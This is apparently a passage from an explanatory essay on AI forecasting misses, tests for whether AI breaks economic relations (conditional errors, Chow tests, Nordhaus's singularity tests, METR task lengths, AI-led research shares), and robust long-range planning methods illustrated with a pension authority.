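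Hardly anyone had expected it so soon. The table's dates for the Riemann hypothesis come from *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Olympiad dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Metaculus is a website that combines many people's forecasts.

| Event | Forecaster | Forecast made | Date expected | Date it happened |
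|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold | Superforecasters | 2022 | 2035 | July 2025 |
| AI wins Olympiad gold | Specialists | 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Riemann hypothesis resolved | Metaculus | July 2026 | 2040s | November 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis resolved | The mathematician Terence Tao | October 2026 | 2050 | November 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis resolved | Metaculus | November 2026 | 2035 | November 2026 |

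The last row is a little unfair. Mowshowitz points out that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat before 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

The warning signs were recent but strong. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. On October 6 it announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. One of them proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the full statement, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked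 through that proof. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone asked at dinner the evening before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

A crude rule based on the past gives a problem that has stayed open for t years a probability of t/(t + s) of staying open for another s years. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so its chance of lasting until 2035 would be 167/176, or 95%. Forecasters on Metaculus put it at 50%. They had already largely abandoned the old relation between a problem's age and its remaining life, presumably because they expected AI to help. That relation did undergo a structural break because machines had joined the people working on such problems, but the forecasters still got the date wrong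 despite expecting the break.

Other forecasts came out better. Metaculus users gave a 0.8% chance that AI would solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, such as Riemann or Navier–Stokes, before July 2025 (Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*), and none had been solved by then. Just over a dozen people gave dates in response to Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). Their median moved from December 2033 to December 2035, but they gave roughly a one-in-four chance to a date before 2030.

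The Riemann proof may not settle that question, which requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge chose the direction of the search and Claude supplied crucial ideas, so it's unclear whether Claude operated independently. Those conditions probably seemed like minor details when the forecasters wrote them.

The meaning of "proof" is also in dispute. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. On their definition, the question "When will someone prove the Riemann hypothesis?" is still open, although the hypothesis's truth isn't in doubt. This is a small conceptual break, because for centuries nobody had to separate knowing that a theorem is true from having an argument people can follow. One nearly always came with the other. Forecasters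 can fix the question by specifying which of the two they mean.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. Mowshowitz reports that the chance of someone resolving P versus NP before 2028, as implied by real-money markets, rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He thought the old price was too low and the new one was an overreaction. With so little agreement about what makes a problem hard for AI, one result was enough to move the price that far.

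### Wrong dates and wrong causes

Most of these misses concern when AI would gain a capability. The forecasters usually had the direction right, but many of the events they expected arrived years early or months late. Such errors matter to a pension authority mainly when they move an event across 2060. If AGI arrives in 2035 rather than 2045, the authority has less time to prepare, but its actuaries still face the same question about wages.

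Testing the relation between AI's abilities and wages requires forecasts of consequences, which are much rarer than forecasts of the abilities themselves. One of the misses on the AI Forecast Ledger dates from 2016, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within about five years. Software did become very good at many kinds of scan, but hospitals went on hiring radiologists, who also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and demand for scans kept growing. Even a forecaster who had known exactly how well the software would read images would have been wrong about the jobs.

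The same list includes another failed prediction, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. This looks much more like an error about timing, at least for the leading laboratories, where AI now does most of the coding.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite radiology to support their view that AI's abilities take a long time to change an occupation. Patel could answer that the software never had all the abilities of a radiologist, so its record is weak evidence about AI that does. Radiology doesn't settle the disagreement, because nobody has yet seen what hospitals do when a machine can perform the whole job.

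Häggström quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that if an AI ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems". Unlike most forecasts about AI, this one specified a condition anyone could check, and it was met on November 20. Two weeks later, it's far too early to judge the consequences he predicted.

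## Which observations would tell the two views apart

Sutherland's remark was about jobs, and economists can start checking it against the next employment figures. But even a huge change in employment wouldn't by itself show that a causal relation had failed. It could be a parameter change, which forecasters can fix by correcting an input. People who expect an epistemic rupture have to find models in many fields that make growing errors even with the right inputs.

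### Giving old models the true inputs

To measure this conditional forecast error, an economist fits a model to old data and then stops adjusting it. Some years later she enters the true values of the inputs and compares the model's answer with what happened. Suppose a labour ministry found the following relation in data from 1985 to 2019, with a typical error of half a percentage point:

employment growth = output growth − 1.5 points

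The table applies it to three later years, with invented figures.

| Year | True output growth | Employment growth from the formula | True employment growth | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 points |
| 2030 | 4% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 1.3 points |
| 2032 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 3.0 points |

The relation fails because growth no longer brings as many jobs as it used to. Growth of 5% would be unusual for a rich country, but that doesn't count against the relation, because the economist entered the true growth figure. If employment had grown by 3.4% in 2032, the relation would have held, even though nobody foresaw the boom.

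Models nearly always fit new data somewhat worse than the data used to build them, so half a point is too strict a standard. To find a fairer one, the economist can fit the model to the data available in 1999 and test it on the next ten years. Repeating this from other starting years shows how fast such relations decay in ordinary times.

A single failure proves little. Suppose researchers test 20 relations, covering things like wages, births and electricity use, and each has a 5% chance of failing by luck. They should expect one failure. The chance of five or more would be about 0.3% if the relations were independent, but a pandemic or a war can upset many at once. So the researchers would also have to show that AI was responsible, for example by checking whether the errors were largest in the industries and countries that used it most.

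Some of the most important relations produce too little data to be tested this way. Coups and revolutions are rare, so nobody could use annual statistics to test whether governments still depend on people's labour for their power.

The test would also fail after a conceptual break, because the economist would have no agreed "true" inputs to enter. Statisticians could watch for such a break by tracking the labour share under two reasonable conventions for splitting small-business owners' income between labour and capital. Results of 0.60 and 0.57 would be tolerable, but a widening gap would be a warning.

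### Dating a break

Economists have formal tests for whether a relation changed. With the Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, they check whether two separate relations, one for each side of a chosen date, fit the data much better than a single relation for the whole period. Let S be the sum of the squared errors from the single relation, T the sum from the two separate ones, k the number of coefficients in each relation, and n the number of observations. Then:

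F = ((S − T) / k) / (T / (n − 2k))

Two relations always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit suggests a break only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain. With 44 observations, two coefficients, S = 98 and T = 80, F is 4.5. If there were no break, chance would produce an F above about 3.2 only 5% of the time, so this result counts as a break.

But that threshold is valid only if the economist chose the date without looking at the data. Anyone who picks the year with the biggest jump will find breaks in pure noise. If she searches every date except those in the first and last 15% of the data, the threshold rises to about 5.9, and 4.5 is no longer high enough. In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended this search to several breaks at unknown dates. Their procedure finds the dates that minimise the total squared error for one break, then for two, and so on, until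 another break would improve the fit no more than expected by chance.

Both methods are slow to detect recent breaks. A search that needs 15% of the data on each side of a break can't date one that happened last year. If annual data start in 1986 and a relation breaks in 2026, the search can't place the break correctly until about 2033.

Small shifts take even longer to tell from noise. Suppose the labour share varies randomly by about one percentage point a year around its average, and the average falls by one point. After n years, the average of the new readings has a standard error of 1/√n points, so it takes about four years for the fall to reach twice the standard error. A fall of half a point would take about 16 years. A fall of ten points would be obvious almost at once, but a slow decline could go on for a decade before anyone could be confident of it.

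AI research has already produced an example of late detection. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of AI capability. It found that the best score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers started training models to reason at length before answering. The data include a model from November 2025, so Epoch AI dated the change well over a year after it happened. This break in a trend doesn't show that any relation between AI and the economy changed.

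### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs in economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he defined a singularity as a point after which advances in computing and AI make economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether one is possible depends mainly on how easily "information" inputs, such as computers and software, can replace everything else. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If q is the factor by which information inputs grow relative to other inputs, then:

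new income ratio = old income ratio × q^((σ − 1)/σ)

The income ratio is what information inputs earn divided by what all other inputs earn. Suppose information inputs earn 10% of all income today, a ratio of 1 to 9, and then become 100 times as plentiful relative to the other inputs. If σ is 2, their share of income rises to about 53%. If σ is 0.5, it falls to about 0.1%, because computing becomes so cheap that almost all spending goes to the inputs that are still scarce. Growth in computing can drive growth in the whole economy only in the first case.

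Nordhaus derived several tests from this idea, including whether growth in productivity and wages was speeding up, whether capital was taking a rising share of income, and whether computers and software were becoming a larger part of capital. Most of the results were negative. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital were both rising, but so slowly that he thought a singularity was many decades away at the earliest.

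His data predate today's AI, but anyone can repeat parts of the exercise. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in "Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent..." (November 2026) that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of the range for the previous two years, so productivity growth is not accelerating and this test is still negative.

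Workers' share of income has kept falling. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of American domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy..." (*International Business Times*, December 2026). That would make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. (This measure is lower than the 0.6 in the pension example partly because it leaves out what self-employed people earn from their own work.) The latest reading doesn't clearly favour a singularity, because it could easily belong to a much older decline. The share was about 58% around 1970 and has fallen since then, with interruptions, by an average of about 0.15 points a year.

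Even positive results on all of Nordhaus's tests wouldn't establish a rupture. His model holds σ constant, so a forecaster who knew its value could predict the acceleration and the shift of income to capital. Nordhaus's formula would therefore pass the conditional-error test perfectly, even though the pension authority's assumption of a fixed wage share would be wrong.

Investors' expectations might give an earlier warning than output does. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. A standard formula for the richer case is:

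real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption

θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. With impatience of 1% and θ of 1, expected growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Ten-year American inflation-linked bonds yielded roughly 2% for most of 2025, well within the range of the past 30 years, so investors as a group didn't seem to be preparing for explosive growth.

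Investors may be wrong, as most forecasters of AI have been. The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth, but a worker who expects AI to take her job would save more, which pushes interest rates down. Heavy borrowing by governments or data-centre builders would push rates up even if nobody expected a transformation. A jump of several percentage points would be worth taking seriously, but steady rates are fairly weak evidence for continuity.

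### Three disputed questions about AI

In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues divide the disagreement about AGI into three questions, which they call cruxes because people who answer them differently end up with different forecasts. For each question, they describe what evidence would help answer it.

Large language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of that review, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. This doesn't disqualify the review, but its figures are worth tracing to their sources before relying on them. For instance, the seven-month doubling time for AI task lengths comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), but some recent news reports wrongly give the original figure as four months.

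The capability question is whether today's kind of AI can become AGI with more computing power and data, or whether researchers need a fundamentally new approach. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so higher scores can't settle the question. Sarma and colleagues would check whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train also improve on unfamiliar problems, causal reasoning, and long, multi-step tasks. They admit that nobody has a good way to distinguish real generalisation from a very sophisticated recombination of the training data.

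Evidence on long tasks is the easiest to find. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measure of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A rough check agrees, since going from nearly five hours to about 40 within a year takes three doublings, or one every four months. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the length would have reached only about 16 hours. The check is rough partly because METR has added longer tasks to its test.

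Forecasters who knew this measure well were still too cautious. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 95% interval for METR's estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the test were long enough to challenge the model.

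These uncertainties affect the trend less than they affect any single reading. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human completion times could move the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal multiples of task length aren't equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours.

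The larger doubt is whether these gains extend to work that no program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its standard for test design, when a year ago models were clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

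The futurist and author Ramez Naam makes the strongest claim of this sort. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to compare the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in practice with the length implied by benchmarks. He estimates that benchmarks implied 26.7 hours in September 2026, which is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's own work. That figure would be about 12 minutes.

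That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it depends heavily on the choice of 80%. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Doubling the length lowered success only modestly, so something other than length, such as vague instructions or missing information, probably causes many of the failures. A standard S-shaped curve through those two figures gives a task length of about 15 minutes at 80% success, close to Naam's estimate, but over two hours at 50%. METR's working week is still nearly 20 times the 50% figure, and anyone who uses benchmark trends to forecast office work directly should allow for that gap.

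### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

On takeoff, Sarma and colleagues ask how fast AI will improve once it matches people at the main intellectual tasks, and whether outsiders will notice in time. Some researchers expect gradual gains over years, some expect AI to compress years of progress into months, and others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to limit the pace. The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI itself does.

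Two companies now publish such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduces an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude has automated. Claude led about 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while people supervised. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index, reports that staff sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work and how much of it was automated, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the ratings. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but no category of work was fully autonomous.

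Claude judges its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. If it overestimates equally every month, the level is too high but the rise is real, whereas if newer versions of Claude overestimate more, part of the rise is not real.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish a task without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours, from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the figures don't isolate improvements in the agents (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for watching over training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

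All of this concerns how much work AI does, which isn't the same as how much faster research goes. Sarma and colleagues point out that laboratories may need ever more automation just to maintain their current pace. Under the bottleneck formula, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed.

METR tried to measure the speed of progress directly, with unusual access to one company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution, though with some doubt. If that's right, much of the gain must come from work that people and Claude share, because Claude leads too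 little of the work to explain it.

Outsiders can't check how much AI has accelerated R&D at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. An acceleration of 1.3 times would fit nearly any view of AI's future, but a sustained acceleration of three times would be hard to reconcile with the idea that bottlenecks dominate.

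Sarma and colleagues expect their diffusion question, how quickly AGI would transform the economy, to be the hardest to answer step by step. It is also the question that matters most for pensions. Low productivity growth fits slow diffusion, but it also fits what economists call a productivity J-curve, in which gains appear in the statistics only after years of reorganisation, as they did with electric motors. Sarma and colleagues think the answer may have to wait until people can observe far more capable systems meeting real obstacles to adoption.

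Researchers might make some progress sooner by following the same firms, under the same laws, across several generations of models. If adoption jumped soon after a better model came out, that would support Patel's view of what slows adoption. Because new models come out every few months, such a study could produce useful results within a year or two.

### What each view predicts

The table compares the predictions of the two views. "Rupture" is the view that by 2060 AI will break the relationships that most long-range forecasts depend on, and "continuity" is the view that it won't.

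| Observation | Expected before a rupture | Expected under continuity | Latest reading | Which view it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | Rises quickly, and progress speeds up with it | Rises, but bottlenecks limit the effect on progress | Anthropic: Claude led 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February. OpenAI: agents finished 46% of two- to four-hour tasks in October, 23% in March | Both, leaning towards rupture |
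| METR's task length | Keeps doubling, and judgement improves too | Keeps doubling on checkable tasks only, or levels off | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months; weaker on judgement | Both |
| Productivity growth | Rises well above its past range | Stays at roughly 1% to 3% | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (United States) | Both, leaning towards continuity |
| Labour share of income | Falls much faster than before | Stable, or continues its slow decline | 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (United States, employees only) | Both |
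| Long-term real interest rates | Rise by several points | Stay within their past range | About 2% in 2025 (United States, ten-year bonds) | Both, leaning towards continuity |
| Conditional errors across many fields | Grow, most of all where people use AI most | Stay near their usual size | No systematic test yet | Neither |

The readings that changed fastest in 2026 all concern what AI can do, and fast progress there is consistent with continuity. The readings that would reveal a broken relation have hardly changed, which is what one would expect either if AI were a normal technology or in the early years of a rupture. The row that would best distinguish the two views is empty, although economists could start filling it with published statistics and existing models.

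### How far an observation should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. A forecaster starts with the odds of a rupture, which are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, and multiplies them by how much likelier the evidence is under rupture than under continuity:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under rupture / probability of the evidence under continuity)

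A prior probability of 0.30 for rupture means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Evidence that is three times as likely under rupture as under the other view raises the odds to about 1.29, which is a probability of 0.56. Even dramatic evidence leaves the probability at 0.30 if it is equally likely under both views.

The American labour share was below 50% in 2026. A forecaster might think that this reading had a 90% probability if a rupture was coming, and a 70% probability otherwise, because the share had long been declining. The ratio is then about 1.3, which raises the forecaster's probability of a rupture from 0.30 to 0.36. If conditional errors grew in a third of all the relations that economists tested, and mostly in industries that relied on AI, the ratio might be ten or more. That would raise the same forecaster's probability from 0.30 to at least 0.81.

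Two pieces of evidence that are each three times more likely under rupture than under the other view would raise the probability of rupture from 0.30 to 0.79, but only if they are independent. METR's task lengths, Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's success rates all rise when a laboratory trains a better model, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would count the same improvement three times.

The fall in public questions on Stack Overflow is weak evidence for either view, because a move to private chats would explain it as well as a loss of knowledge would. Kallel and El Louadi propose looking instead at what people do with the effort AI saves them. If people systematically put it into other work that adds to public knowledge, the central mechanism of the knowledge-collapse model would fail, and if they don't, the case for collapse would be stronger.

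Forecasters should write down these ratios before they know the results. Afterwards, someone who expected a rupture could easily decide that 2.1% productivity growth is what the early J-curve predicts, and someone who expected continuity might believe he had thought all along that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### If the decisive evidence comes too late

Sarma and colleagues raise a serious objection to waiting for evidence. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, people may have to make the most important decisions before any of the three questions has an answer. An acceleration could also happen largely inside laboratories, where outsiders have little access, as the removals from METR's assessment show.

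This objection applies especially to the conditional-error test, because the test detects a break in a relation only after it happens. If bottlenecks kept wages high until AI took over the last human tasks, conditional errors would stay small for years and then become enormous within a few months. Measures of AI's abilities would give more warning, but they are much weaker evidence of whether any relation will fail, and no observation in the table is both early and decisive.

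Whether a break is detected too late depends on the decision. Suppose the relation between output and wages breaks in 2035 and a formal search can't date the break until 2042. Someone who is 31 today would then be 47, with 18 years of contributions still to pay, so the authority could correct much of its mistake, at some cost to her. But a navy that learned in 2042 that its submarines had been easy to find since 2035 might already have lost a war.

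Economists could also get an earlier answer by testing smaller parts of the economy. AI will probably change some occupations years before it changes the national labour share, and monthly payroll records show changes sooner than annual accounts do. Economists could fit a model of programmers' wages and employment to data from before 2022, enter the actual demand for software since then, and compare the model's predictions with what happened. Programming is one of the occupations most exposed to AI, so small errors there would be modest evidence that relations elsewhere in the economy still hold. Large errors would be harder to generalize from, because a program can check much of a programmer's work but hardly any of a nurse's or a manager's.

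## Long-range planning when the causal model may fail

A navy ordering a submarine in 2026 can't wait until 2042 for economists to determine when causal relationships changed, and a pension authority has to set a contribution rate every year. Both must act while people still disagree about whether their models will hold.

Deep uncertainty differs from ordinary risk because planners cannot agree on the causal model or on the probabilities of outcomes. An insurer faces ordinary risk if it has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying this year. It doesn't know who will die, but it can predict the number of claims fairly closely. The economist Frank Knight made a similar distinction in 1921 between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. In *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a handbook of planning methods, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) argue that planners have good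 reason to trust their foresight less than they used to.

The pension authority's problem meets both conditions. Economists disagree about what keeps the wage share stable, and Clancy's method puts the chance that the old regime lasts until 2060 anywhere from below 1% to 68%, depending on whose forecast date for AGI it uses.

### Finding the assumptions a plan rests on

In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead by extending trends. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe the alternative that RAND developed for it. Planners start from an existing plan instead of a forecast, and take five steps:

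1. List the plan's important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would force a significant change of plan.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could overturn before the plan's end date.
3. Choose signposts, which are observations that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Find shaping actions, which help an assumption hold (or help it fail, if failure would be welcome).
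5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains shaping and hedging actions using the example of a dinner date. Taking an unreliable car to the garage beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

An assumption is important here only if the plan would have to change were it false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside allies, but this wasn't important because its plans would have stayed the same if it had to fight alone. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would work, and the plan would have been in serious trouble if they didn't. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them unstated. In the sample they published, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

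For the pension authority, the assumption that the wage share is 0.6 is important and vulnerable. One hedging action would be to draft a law that replaces the 20% contribution on wages with a 12% levy on all income. With output at 200, both raise 24, but the levy's revenue stays the same however income is divided between workers and owners. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether a company owner's dividend is really a wage.

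The method depends on people's judgement of what is plausible. Planners who wrongly dismiss a possibility will leave the assumption that matters off their list of vulnerable ones. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers in 1940 who dismiss the idea of a Japanese air attack on Hawaii. Dewar and colleagues mention the Swiss watchmakers who produced the first digital watch and decided that it had little to do with their business.

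Planners may also identify a vulnerable assumption too late to prepare for its failure. In late 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless boom. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider some downturns, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

### Testing a plan in many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, also at RAND, set out a more computational method, robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts supply some candidate plans, a wide range for each uncertain input, one or more models and a measure of success. A computer then runs every plan through thousands of combinations of inputs, and nobody has to say how likely each combination is. The analysts look for what the failures have in common, change the plan and run it again. They end up knowing the conditions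 under which each plan fails, and often have a plan that does tolerably well in most of the combinations. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using the method to look for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies to cut greenhouse gas emissions.

As a small example for the pension authority, suppose pensions rise only with prices, so the bill in 2060 is 24 whatever happens to output, and suppose workers won't accept a contribution rate above 30%. The plan then fails if total wages are below 24 / 0.3 = 80. The table gives total wages for nine futures.

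| Output in 2060 | Wage share 0.6 | Wage share 0.45 | Wage share 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 72 (fails) | 54 (fails) | 36 (fails) |
| 200 | 120 | 90 | 60 (fails) |
| 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 300 |

The plan fails with today's wage share if growth is weak, and it survives a halved share if AI raises output enough. The authority therefore most needs to watch total wages, though it might have spent years arguing about whether AI will break the relation between output and wages. The plan fails in four of the nine futures, but this doesn't mean it has a 44% chance of failing, because nobody has said how likely each future is.

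The results are limited by the ranges and the model. If no analyst thinks of a wage share below 0.45, the computer never tests one. The model also assumes a fixed pension bill. If pensions followed average wages instead, the authority could stay solvent through a fall in the wage share, but pensioners would get poorer along with workers. The analysts would then need a different measure of success.

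### Putting off decisions until they are due

Dutch water managers have to decide how high to build dikes without knowing how far the sea will rise. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed adaptive pathways for such problems, and the handbook chapter *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (2019) describes the method. Planners list possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop meeting its goal. They use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arise, then draw a diagram like a metro map to show which actions can follow which. They choose an initial action that keeps good later options open and attach signposts to it, with trigger values that leave enough time to prepare the next action.

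London plans its flood defences this way. The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames estuary postpones the decision on how to replace the Thames Barrier until about 2040, and officials review the timetable as they measure the rise in sea level. Waiting is safe there because the sea rises slowly and gauges can detect the change.

The pension authority could try the same thing. Its trigger would be:

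trigger = lowest tolerable wage share + (yearly fall × years needed to prepare)

With output at 200, the lowest tolerable share is 80 / 200 = 0.4. Suppose it takes six years to pass the law on the new levy and build a system to collect it. If the share falls by one percentage point a year, the trigger is 0.46. If it falls by five points a year, the trigger is 0.70, which is above today's 0.6, so the authority should have started already.

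The trigger therefore depends on a guess about speed, which is a causal forecast. If bottlenecks kept the wage share high until it suddenly collapsed, a trigger based on that share would activate too late. The authority would need an earlier but less reliable signpost, such as AI's success at the tasks that still require people.

### Choosing between three plans

Suppose the authority has three plans, with invented costs. Under plan A, it keeps the contribution on wages and changes nothing. Under plan B, it switches to the levy on all income now. Under plan C, it keeps the contribution but passes the law and builds the collection system in advance, so that it can switch quickly if the trigger is reached. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the best plan for the future that occurs.

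| Plan | Cost under continuity | Cost under rupture | Regret under continuity | Regret under rupture | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: change nothing | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| B: switch now | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| C: prepare to switch | 15 | 30 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Plan C isn't the best plan in either future, but it has the smallest maximum regret. If p is the probability of rupture, the expected costs are:

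- A: 100p
- B: 40 − 30p
- C: 15 + 15p

C is cheaper than A if p is above 15/85, or about 0.18, and cheaper than B if p is below 25/45, or about 0.56. Board members who put p at 0.25 and 0.5 can therefore both vote for C without resolving their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 0.05 should prefer A, and someone who puts it at 0.8 should prefer B. An authority that keeps plan A because it doesn't believe in assigning such probabilities is acting as if p were below 0.18.

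C costs 30 under rupture only if the authority notices the trigger in time. If the authority misses it, the cost rises to 90. When the chance of missing it is q, C's average cost under rupture is 30 + 60q, and if q is above one third, C's average regret under rupture is higher than B's maximum regret of 40.

Minimising the maximum regret can also give odd results, because adding a plan nobody wants can change the ranking of the others. Suppose the authority could also choose plan D, borrowing heavily to buy shares in AI companies, which would lose 90 under continuity and gain 15 under rupture. The best result under rupture is now a gain of 15, so C's maximum regret rises from 20 to 45 while B's stays at 40. B now ranks above C, although neither plan has changed. This is a good reason to use regret to find promising plans, but to compare expected costs as well before choosing one.

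### Advice to governments about AGI

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around. Defence planners already take this approach to a crisis over Taiwan, preparing responses without first agreeing on how likely it is.

They also want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revisit assumptions that depend on AGI arriving late. If METR's trend continues, AI could begin completing such software projects in half of its attempts in the first half of 2027.

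Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, but policy didn't change dramatically after any one of these milestones. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI has crossed them. A trigger should therefore start a review rather than an automatic response, though a government can easily postpone a review or ignore its findings.

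When the assets of Sweden's pension system fall short of what it owes, an automatic rule makes pensions grow more slowly or shrink until the two balance. The rule first took effect in 2010, after the financial crisis, although parliament had softened it the year before. It works without anyone knowing why revenue has fallen, so it would respond to a shortfall caused by AI just as it would to one caused by a recession. However, it protects the system by passing the loss on to pensioners. If AI permanently halved contributions, pensions would eventually fall by roughly half too.

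Sarma and colleagues would base each policy on the evidence relevant to it. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even before anyone sells it. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages before helping workers, but they need years to build the unemployment insurance and retraining programmes that would provide that help. Some investments, such as hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, are worth making no matter when AGI arrives.

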